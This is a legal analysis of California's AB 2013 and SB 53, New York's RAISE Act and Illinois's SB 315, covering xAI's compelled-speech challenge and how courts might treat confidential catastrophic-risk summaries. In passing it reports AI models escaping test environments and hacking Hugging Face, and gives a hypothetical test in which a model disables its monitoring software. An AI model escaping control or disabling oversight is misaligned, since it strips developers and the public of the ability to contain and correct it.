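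Applying *Central Hudson*, the judge thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. But he did not conclude that the law would survive. Evidence might show that high-level summaries help little with important decisions, or that California had demanded more than it needed. The state might also have to show an interest beyond satisfying curiosity. xAI had therefore shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

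The lack of evidence hurt xAI. The judge criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, Bloomberg Law reports. Yet he also wrote that under *Central Hudson* "the State must establish" that its law passes. xAI can reasonably ask why gaps in the record counted against it and not against California. But xAI overstates the ruling in its Supreme Court brief by claiming that a consumer's theoretical use for the data was enough for the state to pass intermediate scrutiny, an issue the judge expressly left open.

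### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591), and the trial judge paused the case in the meantime. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that xAI's opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom." California replied in July that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. It also argued that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where their biases might come from, and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The point about biases carries some risk for the state, because the judge had rejected xAI's claim that the summaries were political partly by treating bias as only one of many things a customer might care about.

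Outside groups urged the court to review the law more leniently than the trial judge had. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, argued for *Zauderer* review and called the summary "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label." Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's similar argument for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about products. The label comparison works well for broad categories of data, but less well if California requires a list of particular sources or a detailed account of how a developer cleans its data, since a food label lists ingredients, not the recipe.

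A Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, which cites Reuters, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Fourth Circuit had a similar worry about Maryland's inspections of political-ad records, but Forrest's question has more basis in the statute because AB 2013's twelve topics are a minimum. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. A ruling for xAI would block enforcement against the company while the case continues, but it would not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

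The outcome could also change if the Supreme Court reverses *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price case. Judge Bernal's view of commercial speech depends heavily on that decision, so a reversal would remove much of the support for his order.

### Which arguments need a public audience

xAI does not limit its claimed right of silence to public statements. Its Supreme Court brief says that the government, as well as consumers, may want to know how companies train their models, and that the First Amendment protects xAI's right not to tell them. Some of its arguments would therefore apply equally to a confidential filing, but others assume that customers or competitors will read the summaries.

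| xAI's argument | If only a regulator read the summary |
|---|---|
| A company has a right not to state facts about itself | Unchanged |
| The law dictates content and exempts favored uses | Unchanged |
| Commercial-speech tests do not apply to a company that is not already speaking | Unchanged |
| The summaries are not commercial speech | Stronger, because they would not inform customers |
| Consumers cannot use the information | Irrelevant, unless the state still claims to be helping consumers |
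| Competitors will copy the model | Much weaker, if the agency keeps the summary secret |

The third argument, from xAI's Supreme Court brief, is that a state may sometimes add facts to an advertisement, but the lenient tests have "no role to play" when a company would otherwise say nothing. If the justices accepted this, it would threaten reports to agencies as much as public postings, because companies rarely file such reports by choice. It would also make AB 2013 harder to defend than a warning on a package. The usual reply, from Volokh, is that a free-standing statement interferes less with a company's own message.

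Confidentiality would not help the state on every point. It would make the speech look less commercial, as with Oregon's price reports. The state would also need a different purpose, such as enforcing copyright or privacy law, and evidence that the summaries served that purpose.

xAI's complaint about vagueness would be less serious if developers filed their summaries confidentially with a regulator. xAI says it can't tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. A nervous developer may therefore reveal too much, and it cannot take back what it has posted publicly. In a confidential filing, the extra detail would stay hidden from competitors.

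### Trade secrets and the regulator

Confidential filing would help the state most with xAI's property claim. xAI says that its choice of sources, the amount of data it uses and its cleaning methods are valuable because competitors do not know them. Posting them would destroy that value, and AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark information as confidential. xAI points out in its motion that Oregon's law does. AB 2013 also covers models released before it passed. xAI began developing its models in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, so it can say that it did not expect to have to publish this information.

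Sokhansanj observes that other AI laws, including SB 53, may send sensitive information to regulators and limit its release to the public. He calls such provisions a "safety valve" that can reduce trade-secret claims, though they do not remove every concern and may make a law less transparent. This fits the economics of xAI's complaint, because telling a regulator where xAI gets its data would not let competitors copy Grok unless the regulator leaked the information or later published it.

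The safety valve applies to the Fifth Amendment claim, however, and a company can still be compelled to speak when its secrets are safe. The Fifth Amendment claim also requires a valuable secret, which may be hard to find in a summary as general as OpenAI's. xAI could press its First Amendment claim without one, even if everything California wanted to know were already public.

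## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require to be filed in confidence

AB 2013, the law that xAI is fighting, gives developers no way to keep a training-data summary from their competitors. Under SB 53, developers publish their frameworks and model reports, but only the state receives their reports of serious incidents and their summaries of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the duty to send these summaries in one sentence, which leaves developers a lot of freedom.

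### Who has to file, and about what

Under the Act, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained one, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Only a "large frontier developer" has to file summaries. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer below that threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to send the state anything about the risks of routine internal use of its models.

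These thresholds may change. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether to update them.

A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

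- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, and from combinations with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

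The thresholds are high. A model that escaped from a test and copied another company's files would have evaded its developer's control, but the risk of such an escape is "catastrophic" only if it could foreseeably lead to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The developer decides this by making its own forecast.

### What the summary must contain

A large developer must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The Act does not specify a length, a format or a method of assessment. It does not require the developer to name the models, give the results, describe its precautions or state whether outsiders checked the work.

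The sentence requires a summary of "any" assessment but does not itself require a developer to assess anything. That duty comes indirectly from the published framework, which must describe how the developer approaches "[a]ssessing and managing" catastrophic risk from internal use, and with which the developer must then comply. A company that promised one assessment a year might therefore have something new to summarize in only one quarter. The Act does not make clear whether it would have to file in the other three.

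"Internal use" has no definition either. It plainly covers engineers using an unreleased model to write the company's software, but it is less clear whether it covers a model the company is only testing.

Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to OES in writing. OES does not have to approve the schedule. If OES thought a two-year interval was unreasonable, its only obvious recourse under the Act would be to ask the attorney general to sue.

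Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A single penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that has to file. A developer is liable if it fails to send a "compliant document," but there are so few requirements for the contents that it would be much harder to prove that a thin summary did not comply than to prove that a developer had not filed at all.

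The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers the summaries too, because it is not limited to public statements. It exempts statements, including forecasts that turn out to be wrong, if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. The redaction clause does not cover the summaries, but a company that writes its own summary can usually leave such details out.

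### Where a summary goes

Developers submit summaries through a secure online portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can use the same portal to report incidents. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to protect the summaries from unauthorized access and to limit them to personnel with "a specific need to know." The Act requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review or respond to the summaries.

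The California constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on public access, such as the summaries' exemption from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature therefore included a finding that the summaries and incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The finding does not mention trade secrets, which companies may care about at least as much.

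An exemption only frees an agency from having to release a record on request. The need-to-know rule obliges OES to keep the summaries from other people, and the Act provides no penalty for an official who breaks it.

The Act is less clear about who else in government may see a summary. It allows OES or the attorney general to send incident reports, and reports from employees who raise safety concerns, to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, OES or the attorney general must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Because the Legislature named those two kinds of report but not the summaries, the natural inference is that OES should keep the summaries to itself. But the need-to-know rule covers "personnel" without specifying whose, so OES could argue that an official at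 another agency qualifies.

Only the attorney general can sue over a deficient summary, but the Act does not provide for that office to receive the summaries. The Act also does not settle how much of a summary would stay secret if it became evidence in such a lawsuit.

OES's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027. It must give "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents that OES has reviewed and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report goes to the Legislature and the governor. The state's online register of agency reports (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) has a place for a link to it. The attorney general must produce a similar report on employees' disclosures. Neither report has to cover the summaries, so the public may not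 even learn how many OES has received.

### Overlap with what developers publish

A developer's public framework must explain how the company assesses and manages risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The confidential summaries sent to OES cover the assessments themselves. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

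The transparency report overlaps more directly. A developer publishes it when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of the model's catastrophic risks, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Many companies already publish such information in "system cards" for their models, and the Act lets them use these cards to meet the requirement.

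An assessment of how a company used a model internally before release may belong in the public report as well as in the summary to OES, because the framework covers internal use and the Act does not exclude such an assessment from the report. The public report has a more detailed list of required contents than the summary, since it must cover results and outside evaluators. Even that list is loose. According to the analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the published disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks.

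The two documents differ most for models that a company does not release. A developer can use a model internally for months before it must publish a report on it, and it doesn't have to publish one at all unless it releases the model. Until release, the summary to OES may be the only required document about that particular model's risks.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*), and they take effect on January 1, 2027. The computing and revenue thresholds match California's, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the definitions of catastrophic risk as identical.

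Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large developers will send their summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The requirement is worded almost the same as California's, including the three-month default, but a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule.

New York's office will also be much freer to share what it receives. It may send summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it must consider sending them to the state attorney general. It may take trade secrets and security into account when sending summaries, whereas California's officials must strongly consider them before sharing an incident report. Access within the office is limited to personnel "authorized to know," a looser standard than a specific need to know. Under the bill, New York's public-records law does not apply to any report that the office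 passes to another government body.

The main public-records exemption seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers internal-use assessments under section 1421 of New York's business law, but the duty to file summaries is in section 1422. California's exemption refers to the right section, so New York's drafters may have moved the duty and forgotten to update the reference. Someone who wanted to see a summary could try to exploit the mistake, but a court would probably correct it, because read literally the exemption for internal-use assessments would protect no filings.

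The New York office can also make rules, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore specify what a summary must contain. But SB 53 lets OES adopt regulations only to recognize federal incident-reporting rules as substitutes for California's.

Starting in 2028, the New York office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report containing incident statistics and "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety." That information could include general findings from the summaries, provided that they do not compromise trade secrets or security. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

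New York will also require each large developer to file a disclosure statement listing its owners and contact details. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed one, so the public will know which companies accept that the law covers them. California publishes no such list under SB 53.

### Illinois's version

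Illinois has an equivalent law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7, a Tuesday, while the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that he signed on a Monday. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers do not have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until 2028. It sets no later date for filing summaries, so that duty presumably begins when the law takes effect.

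The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* directs developers to send the summaries to the state's emergency management agency, also every three months by default. The agency apparently must agree to any other schedule, though the act's wording is ambiguous. Both the agency and the attorney general must restrict the summaries to personnel with a specific need to know, which suggests that the attorney general may hold copies. The summaries are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act. As in California, the clause on sharing reports with other parts of government mentions incident reports but not the summaries.

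The audits may show the public whether a large developer filed its summaries, but not what they contained. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer has complied with a section of the law that includes the duty to file them. The auditor can see whatever materials it reasonably needs, subject to the developer's security rules, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

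In Illinois, following a recognized federal standard also counts as compliance with the whole law, to the extent that the developer meets the standard. In California and New York, it can satisfy only the incident-reporting rules, so the developer must still file summaries. A federal regime with equivalent incident reporting and independent audits could therefore end the summaries in Illinois.

| Document | Recipient | Who may see it |
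|---|---|---|
| Framework (all three states) | The public, on the developer's website | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report (all three states) | The public, on the developer's website | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| California internal-use summary | OES | Personnel with a specific need to know |
| California incident report | OES | OES, and any part of state or federal government to which OES or the attorney general properly sends it |
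| New York internal-use summary | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Authorized personnel, and other government bodies that the office chooses |
| Illinois internal-use summary | The emergency management agency | Personnel there and in the attorney general's office with a specific need to know |
| Illinois audit report, from 2028 | The agency, the attorney general and the public | Anyone, apart from redactions |

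A company that operates in all three states will probably write one summary and file it in each. If it does, California's strict access rules will protect the text less than they seem to, because New York will be free to share it with other governments.

### Filing in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but little is publicly known about how the filings have worked. The Cal OES page quotes the sentence on summaries and links to the portal. It has no instructions on what a summary should contain, no sample, no count of filings and no names of companies that have filed. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether every large developer has filed, or whether any has chosen a schedule other than every three months.

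In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California was still at the beginning of implementation, with choices to make about which companies to cover, how detailed the published frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. Michael Chen, a co-author, now works at OES.

The year's best-known incidents did not trigger SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

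The confidential summaries were not a reliable substitute. If OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risks of using those models internally, it owed OES a summary on whatever schedule applied. But the law requires summaries of assessments, not accounts of events, and OpenAI could have argued that testing a model does not count as internal use.

### Proposals to change the law

On August 21, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. None of the requests Constantin describes would change what the summaries contain, when they are due or who may read them.

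The Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model partway through training may not yet count. If the law covered such models and required developers to monitor them, companies would probably assess the models' risks more often, and they would have to summarize each assessment of internal use.

On September 18, Newsom asked state agencies in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to recommend changes, including independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and "risk assessments" that companies must file. The summaries are the only internal-risk filings under SB 53, so the order seems to include them. An outside reviewer would need to see the assessment behind a summary to verify it, so a private party would read a document that now goes only to the state. Newsom also asked about placing verifiers inside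 the companies, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and widening the definition of a reportable incident.

The state released its recommendations on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes them. The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The announcement proposes wider incident reporting and more transparency about automated AI research, but no change to the confidentiality of the summaries. That transparency could still overlap with what the summaries cover, since a company that uses a model to build its next one is using it internally.

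These proposals are not law. California's 2026 legislative session closed with the September 30 deadline for signing bills (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). The list of state AI safety laws in Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), compiled in mid-November, includes no amendment to SB 53. It includes two new laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit.

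Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Moses explains that California bills usually take effect the following January, unless they pass as urgent measures with a two-thirds vote or the state acts by another route, such as the budget. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore not change California's summaries until 2028, a year after the New York and Illinois filings begin.

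## How a court would judge SB 53's confidential risk summaries

A developer that objected to SB 53's summaries would probably sue in a federal trial court in California, where Ninth Circuit decisions bind the judge. Keeping the summaries confidential would not be enough for the state to win there. California's best argument is that the summaries concern technical dangers, not political opinions. The state's main weakness is that a company using its own model in private is not selling anything, so the summaries are hard to classify as commercial speech.

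### Whether the First Amendment applies at all

In the Ninth Circuit, the First Amendment applies even when a law compels a company to report confidentially to the government. California argued otherwise in *NetChoice*, which concerned assessments of risks to children that were as confidential as SB 53's summaries. The Ninth Circuit answered that forcing a company to disclose even purely commercial information triggers First Amendment review. It repeated this for reports to government in general in *Stolfi*, the drug-price case. But the Ninth Circuit also counted rational-basis review among the tests that a disclosure law might face. A judge could therefore accept that the First Amendment applies to the summaries and still require very little justification from the state.

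Courts elsewhere might accept a bolder argument. New York and Illinois will begin collecting similar summaries in 2027, and federal courts there do not have to follow *NetChoice*. Those states could cite *Sindel* and *Full Value*, which treated reports to the IRS and the SEC as part of the "essential operations" of government, not as compelled messages. But those reports consisted mostly of names and numbers, and summarizing the danger that a model might escape a company's control requires far more judgment. New York would also have to distinguish its federal appeals court's ruling for the inmate who refused to inform on others.

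A state relying on this exception would also have to explain which government operation the summaries serve. The IRS uses reports of cash payments to find tax evaders, but SB 53 does not require OES to do anything with a summary. Branum's theory, set out for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, raises the same difficulty. It favors lenient review for reports that show compliance with a rule about conduct, such as a developer's report that its data centers get at least half their power from renewable sources, as a new law requires.

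The connection is weaker in SB 53, which does not limit how much risk a developer may take. It instead requires a developer to follow its own published framework, and the attorney general, who enforces that requirement, does not receive the summaries. California could reply that the summaries show whether a developer is carrying out the assessments it promised in its framework. That purpose is reasonable, but the state would have a stronger case if OES checked the summaries against the frameworks.

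### Reconciling NetChoice and Stolfi

One three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit cannot overrule another, so a trial judge has to follow both *NetChoice*, which applied strict scrutiny to a confidential report, and *Stolfi*, which upheld a partly public one under intermediate scrutiny. The judge must also follow *X Corp.*, the case on content moderation reports.

The decisions are easiest to reconcile by what companies had to report. California lost the two internet cases because it made companies take positions on harmful or hateful speech, and Oregon won because it asked about costs and prices. On this reading, which the *Stolfi* majority preferred, a reporting requirement gets strict scrutiny only if it compels a political or ideological statement. The *NetChoice* opinion supports the distinction, since the judges wrote that a duty to report other types of risk "might not create a problem."

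The fit is imperfect, because the *NetChoice* panel applied the usual commercial-speech factors and, as Judge Bea objected in *Stolfi*, never called the required opinions political or ideological. Judge Koh answered that the panel had described the subject of those opinions as highly controversial. On *X Corp.*, she wrote that a decision is not precedent on an issue the judges never considered.

One approach makes strict scrutiny the default for noncommercial reports, and the other limits it to political or ideological statements. Both led to the same result in *NetChoice*, *X Corp.* and *Stolfi*, because the reports on online content were political and noncommercial, and the drug-price reports were commercial and nonpolitical. A summary about whether an unreleased model could evade its developer's control is arguably neither commercial nor political. If so, it will get strict scrutiny only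 under the first approach. Under the second, the judge will have to choose a milder test, and *Stolfi* did not specify one.

A trial judge is more likely to follow Koh's reading, because it gives effect to all three decisions and does not endanger routine forms such as the charities' Form 990. But that reading is not binding, and a judge who agreed with Judge Bea's dissent would have reasonable grounds for applying strict scrutiny. If Ninth Circuit judges decided that the precedents conflicted, they could rehear the question before a larger panel.

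### Facts, forecasts and ideology

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material." Deciding whether a risk meets that description requires a forecast, and there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. A challenger would argue that the forecast depends on a company's beliefs about how models behave and how well its safeguards work, subjects on which experts disagree. In the cases on acrylamide and glyphosate, scientific disagreement alone was enough to make a warning controversial.

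The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, takes this position. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argues that requiring developers to hypothesize about future safety risks makes them "express a view" on politically fraught topics and is probably unconstitutional. In *AI Model Facts*, he adds that *NetChoice* limits even disclosures made solely to the government.

Perault is right that confidentiality does not remove First Amendment limits. But he takes his key phrases from decisions about what people may post or read online, and he does not address the passage in *NetChoice* about other types of risk. His main practical complaint, that disclosure laws burden startups, is weak here because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must file the summaries.

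California could say that forecasting a technical failure is ordinary professional work. Taxpayers, for example, estimate the value of property without being seen as taking a political position. The state has a better argument from *Stolfi*, in which the majority thought a drug company could report what it had considered in setting a price "as a matter of historical fact." Similarly, a developer that writes "our March assessment rated this risk as low" is stating a fact about the assessment, even if the rating later proves wrong. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer need not guarantee its forecast.

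Sokhansanj and Arnold mention a similar case in which a court applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to an SEC rule requiring companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares. Such an explanation involves judgment but concerns the company's own decision. Unlike an AI risk summary, it also gives investors information about a transaction.

The argument from historical fact has limits. Bea pointed out that California had also asked for historical facts in *X Corp.*, and a state should not be able to compel a company to disclose any opinion just by asking what it thought in the past. Koh herself acknowledged in a footnote that a report revealing internal strategy might not be "purely factual" under *Zauderer*. A court could easily find that the summaries depend too much on judgment for *Zauderer* to apply, without finding them ideological.

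California has a stronger argument on the separate issue of whether the summaries are ideological. SB 53 does not require a developer to say whether AI research should slow down or whether the government should regulate it, and the developer can report that it found no catastrophic risk. Branum warns that if a law required developers to state in their terms of service that AI may pose existential risks to humanity, a court might refuse to treat that notice as factual or uncontroversial. Such a law would make companies present the state's opinion to their customers under their own names, whereas SB 53 does not dictate a developer's conclusions.

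SB 53 does define the risk that companies must assess, and the *X Corp.* judges objected to making companies describe their practices in the state's terms. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. But the threshold in SB 53 is a number of casualties or a sum of money, which is much less contestable than "extremism." A company that disagrees with the threshold can still report whether its assessment found a risk that large.

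The Ninth Circuit's newer ruling on California's climate laws gives challengers some encouragement. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A forecast of harm from AI is more like a forecast of losses from climate change than like a drug price. But indirect emissions are quantities, and the court blocked that requirement too, so the ruling does not simply separate facts from forecasts. The climate-risk reports are also meant for the public, unlike SB 53's confidential summaries.

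### A model's conduct and a model's answers

Most of the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers are actions a model might take, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's control. An engineer can assess these risks without judging anyone's opinions. But the definition also covers "expert-level assistance" with weapons, which a model would often provide by answering questions. A challenger could argue that a developer deciding which answers are dangerous is doing what social networks had to do in *NetChoice*.

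This is the closest that SB 53 comes to regulating speech, and a company could build a broader argument on it. In a16z's *AI and the First Amendment*, a panel discussion that Perault hosted, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina expected developers to argue that their choices in building a model are expressive because those choices shape its output. He said the opposing argument is that developers are basically building a machine. If courts accepted the developers' argument, a report on how a company restricts its model's answers would look more like a report on editorial policy.

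California would still have good replies. The Act excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, so the assessment concerns the extra practical help a model gives, not the ideas it conveys. The people receiving answers during internal use are mostly the developer's own staff. Allon Kedem, who represents the drug companies in *Stolfi* and was the other panelist to address safety practices, relied on the difficulty of defining harmful or hateful speech, but a biological weapon is much easier to define without taking a political side.

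The judges in *NetChoice* also objected that companies had to shield children from whatever they had identified as harmful in their assessments. SB 53 imposes a weaker duty. A developer must comply with its published framework, which has to describe how it responds to dangerous capabilities, so an assessment could oblige it to restrict some of its model's answers. But a developer does not have to reduce a risk just because it appears in a summary. The developer also writes its own framework, and restrictions on help with mass-casualty weapons suppress far less lawful speech than restrictions on posts about eating disorders.

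A company might also argue that the summaries express its general views about AI safety and do not describe a product. SB 53 leaves room for this argument because it does not require a summary to name a model. The law would be easier to defend if it required each summary to identify the model and the assessment. The summaries would then be closer to the "product-specific" reports in *Stolfi*, although a model that only employees can use is less clearly a product.

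### Summarizing an assessment that already exists

The children's law required businesses to write assessments in a form the state prescribed. SB 53 is less intrusive because it requires only a summary of an assessment the developer has already done. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the *X Corp.* judges suggested a state could require platforms to disclose their existing moderation policies.

*University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision that Branum cites, also helps California. The Court required a university to give the federal employment-discrimination agency confidential records of tenure discussions, which contained professors' opinions of a colleague. The case suggests that an agency may obtain opinions it needs when they are already on file. However, the agency was investigating a particular complaint, and nobody had to write anything new.

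A developer has to write a summary and choose which findings matter, and it risks a penalty of up to $1 million if the summary is materially misleading. The state is also partly responsible for the underlying assessment, because it requires the developer's framework to explain how the developer assesses internal-use risk. A challenger would argue that California makes a company form an opinion and then report it.

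That description is fair, but it applies to many ordinary reports. For example, a manufacturer has to investigate an accident before it can report the cause. California could weaken the objection further by letting developers submit an extract from their assessments instead of a summary. Some would probably still prefer to write a summary, since it lets them leave out trade secrets and choose their own words.

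### No customer and no donor

Internal use is California's most serious difficulty if the case depends on whether the summaries are commercial speech. When a developer's engineers use an unreleased model to write the company's software, there is no buyer or price, so the summary has no transaction to describe. Judge Bernal classified AB 2013's training-data summaries as commercial largely because the public could use them to choose between models. The public can't use SB 53's summaries that way because OES keeps them secret.

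The state could answer that developers use internal models to build the products they sell, and often release the same models later. It could also cite *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit drew on *Zauderer* to uphold a federal rule requiring storm sewer operators to teach the public about safe waste disposal, even though those lessons did not propose a sale. However, the lessons informed people who used the sewers, whereas the summaries inform only officials.

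The summaries are probably not commercial speech. If so, California would face strict scrutiny under the approach that PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, urged in *Stolfi*. Under Oregon's approach, the lack of a customer would not matter. Oregon could win under either approach, but California may need the court to adopt Oregon's, a question *Stolfi* left open.

A developer would gain little from arguing freedom of association. A summary does not have to identify members, donors or political allies, so disclosure would not normally deter anyone from associating with the developer. Koh also observed in *Stolfi* that nothing in the Supreme Court's donor-list decision suggests the justices treated that reporting rule as compelled speech subject to strict scrutiny. An association claim would become plausible if OES asked which advocacy groups had advised a developer, but SB 53 does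 not require that information.

### A hypothetical form in three drafts

The wording of a reporting requirement could matter more than who reads the reports. Suppose a state agency replaced SB 53's one-sentence duty with an official form, which a developer had to complete for an unreleased model that its engineers use to write software. The agency would keep every answer confidential. OES has no power to issue such a form, but New York's office might, since it can make rules.

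Under one draft, the developer reports only test results, listing the model, date, method and outcome of each test of catastrophic risk. An entry might read, "In 500 trials, the model disabled its monitoring software twice." Under Koh's approach, a court would apply rational-basis or intermediate scrutiny to this form, and the form should pass either. The state has a strong interest in learning of dangers that could kill many people, and an emergency agency can plan better if it knows which ones are emerging.

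Under the obvious alternatives, the state would get information too late or not get enough of it. A developer publishes a transparency report only when it releases a model, and it reports a critical safety incident only after discovering one. Voluntary reporting would be less intrusive, but the California Legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The summary requirement also fits its purpose fairly well, because it covers only large developers and very serious harms, and the records it requires are ones they need for their own safety work.

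The test-results form might survive strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws do. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and a judge would struggle to name a milder measure that revealed the same dangers before release. But the judges in *NetChoice* were quick to assume that voluntary measures would work, and a judge could do the same here. California would also need evidence that officials read the results and could act on them.

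Another draft of the form reads, "Does this model pose a catastrophic risk? Explain why or why not." The developer must now make a prediction and defend it. If the judge follows Koh, the question still does not require a political statement, and intermediate scrutiny is the most sensible test. The state's interest is the same, and it can also argue that a developer's own conclusion is valuable because outsiders know much less about an unreleased model.

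The fit is weaker because a yes-or-no question forces a company to turn an uncertain estimate into a near-admission, and a "yes" would be useful to a lawyer for future victims. A company worried about that might run fewer assessments or write very cautious answers, which would defeat the purpose of the requirement. The state could avoid much of this problem by asking what the company's assessment concluded, how confident its staff were and what evidence they relied on, or by making the explanation optional. Because those alternatives exist, the yes-or-no question could narrowly pass or fail intermediate scrutiny and would probably fail strict scrutiny.

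Under the last draft, a developer would report how its model's answers on elections, immigration, abortion and other political subjects may cause harm, and what it is doing about that harm. A court would apply strict scrutiny to this form under either approach in *Stolfi*, because a company cannot complete it without deciding which political statements are harmful. Branum gives the similar example of a law requiring a developer to disclose how it trains a model to avoid hate speech or political misinformation, and says this "speech about speech" may face the strictest test.

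The political form would almost certainly fail. The government has no legitimate interest in discouraging lawful political opinions, and it can enforce laws against fraud or threats. Keeping the answers secret would not help, since an official could still press the developer to change its model's responses about an election. The form would also go well beyond SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk does not cover bad political answers.

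| Hypothetical form | If only political or ideological reports get strict scrutiny | If all noncommercial reports get it |
|---|---|---|
| List the tests and their results | Rational-basis or intermediate scrutiny; upheld | Strict scrutiny; uncertain |
| Say whether and why the model poses a catastrophic risk | Intermediate scrutiny; could go either way | Strict scrutiny; probably struck down |
| Say how its political answers may cause harm | Strict scrutiny; struck down | Strict scrutiny; struck down |

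SB 53 falls between a requirement to report test results and a requirement to give a verdict. A summary of an assessment will usually contain some conclusions, but the Act does not require developers to give a yes-or-no answer or defend one. That flexibility makes the duty less burdensome and easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge.

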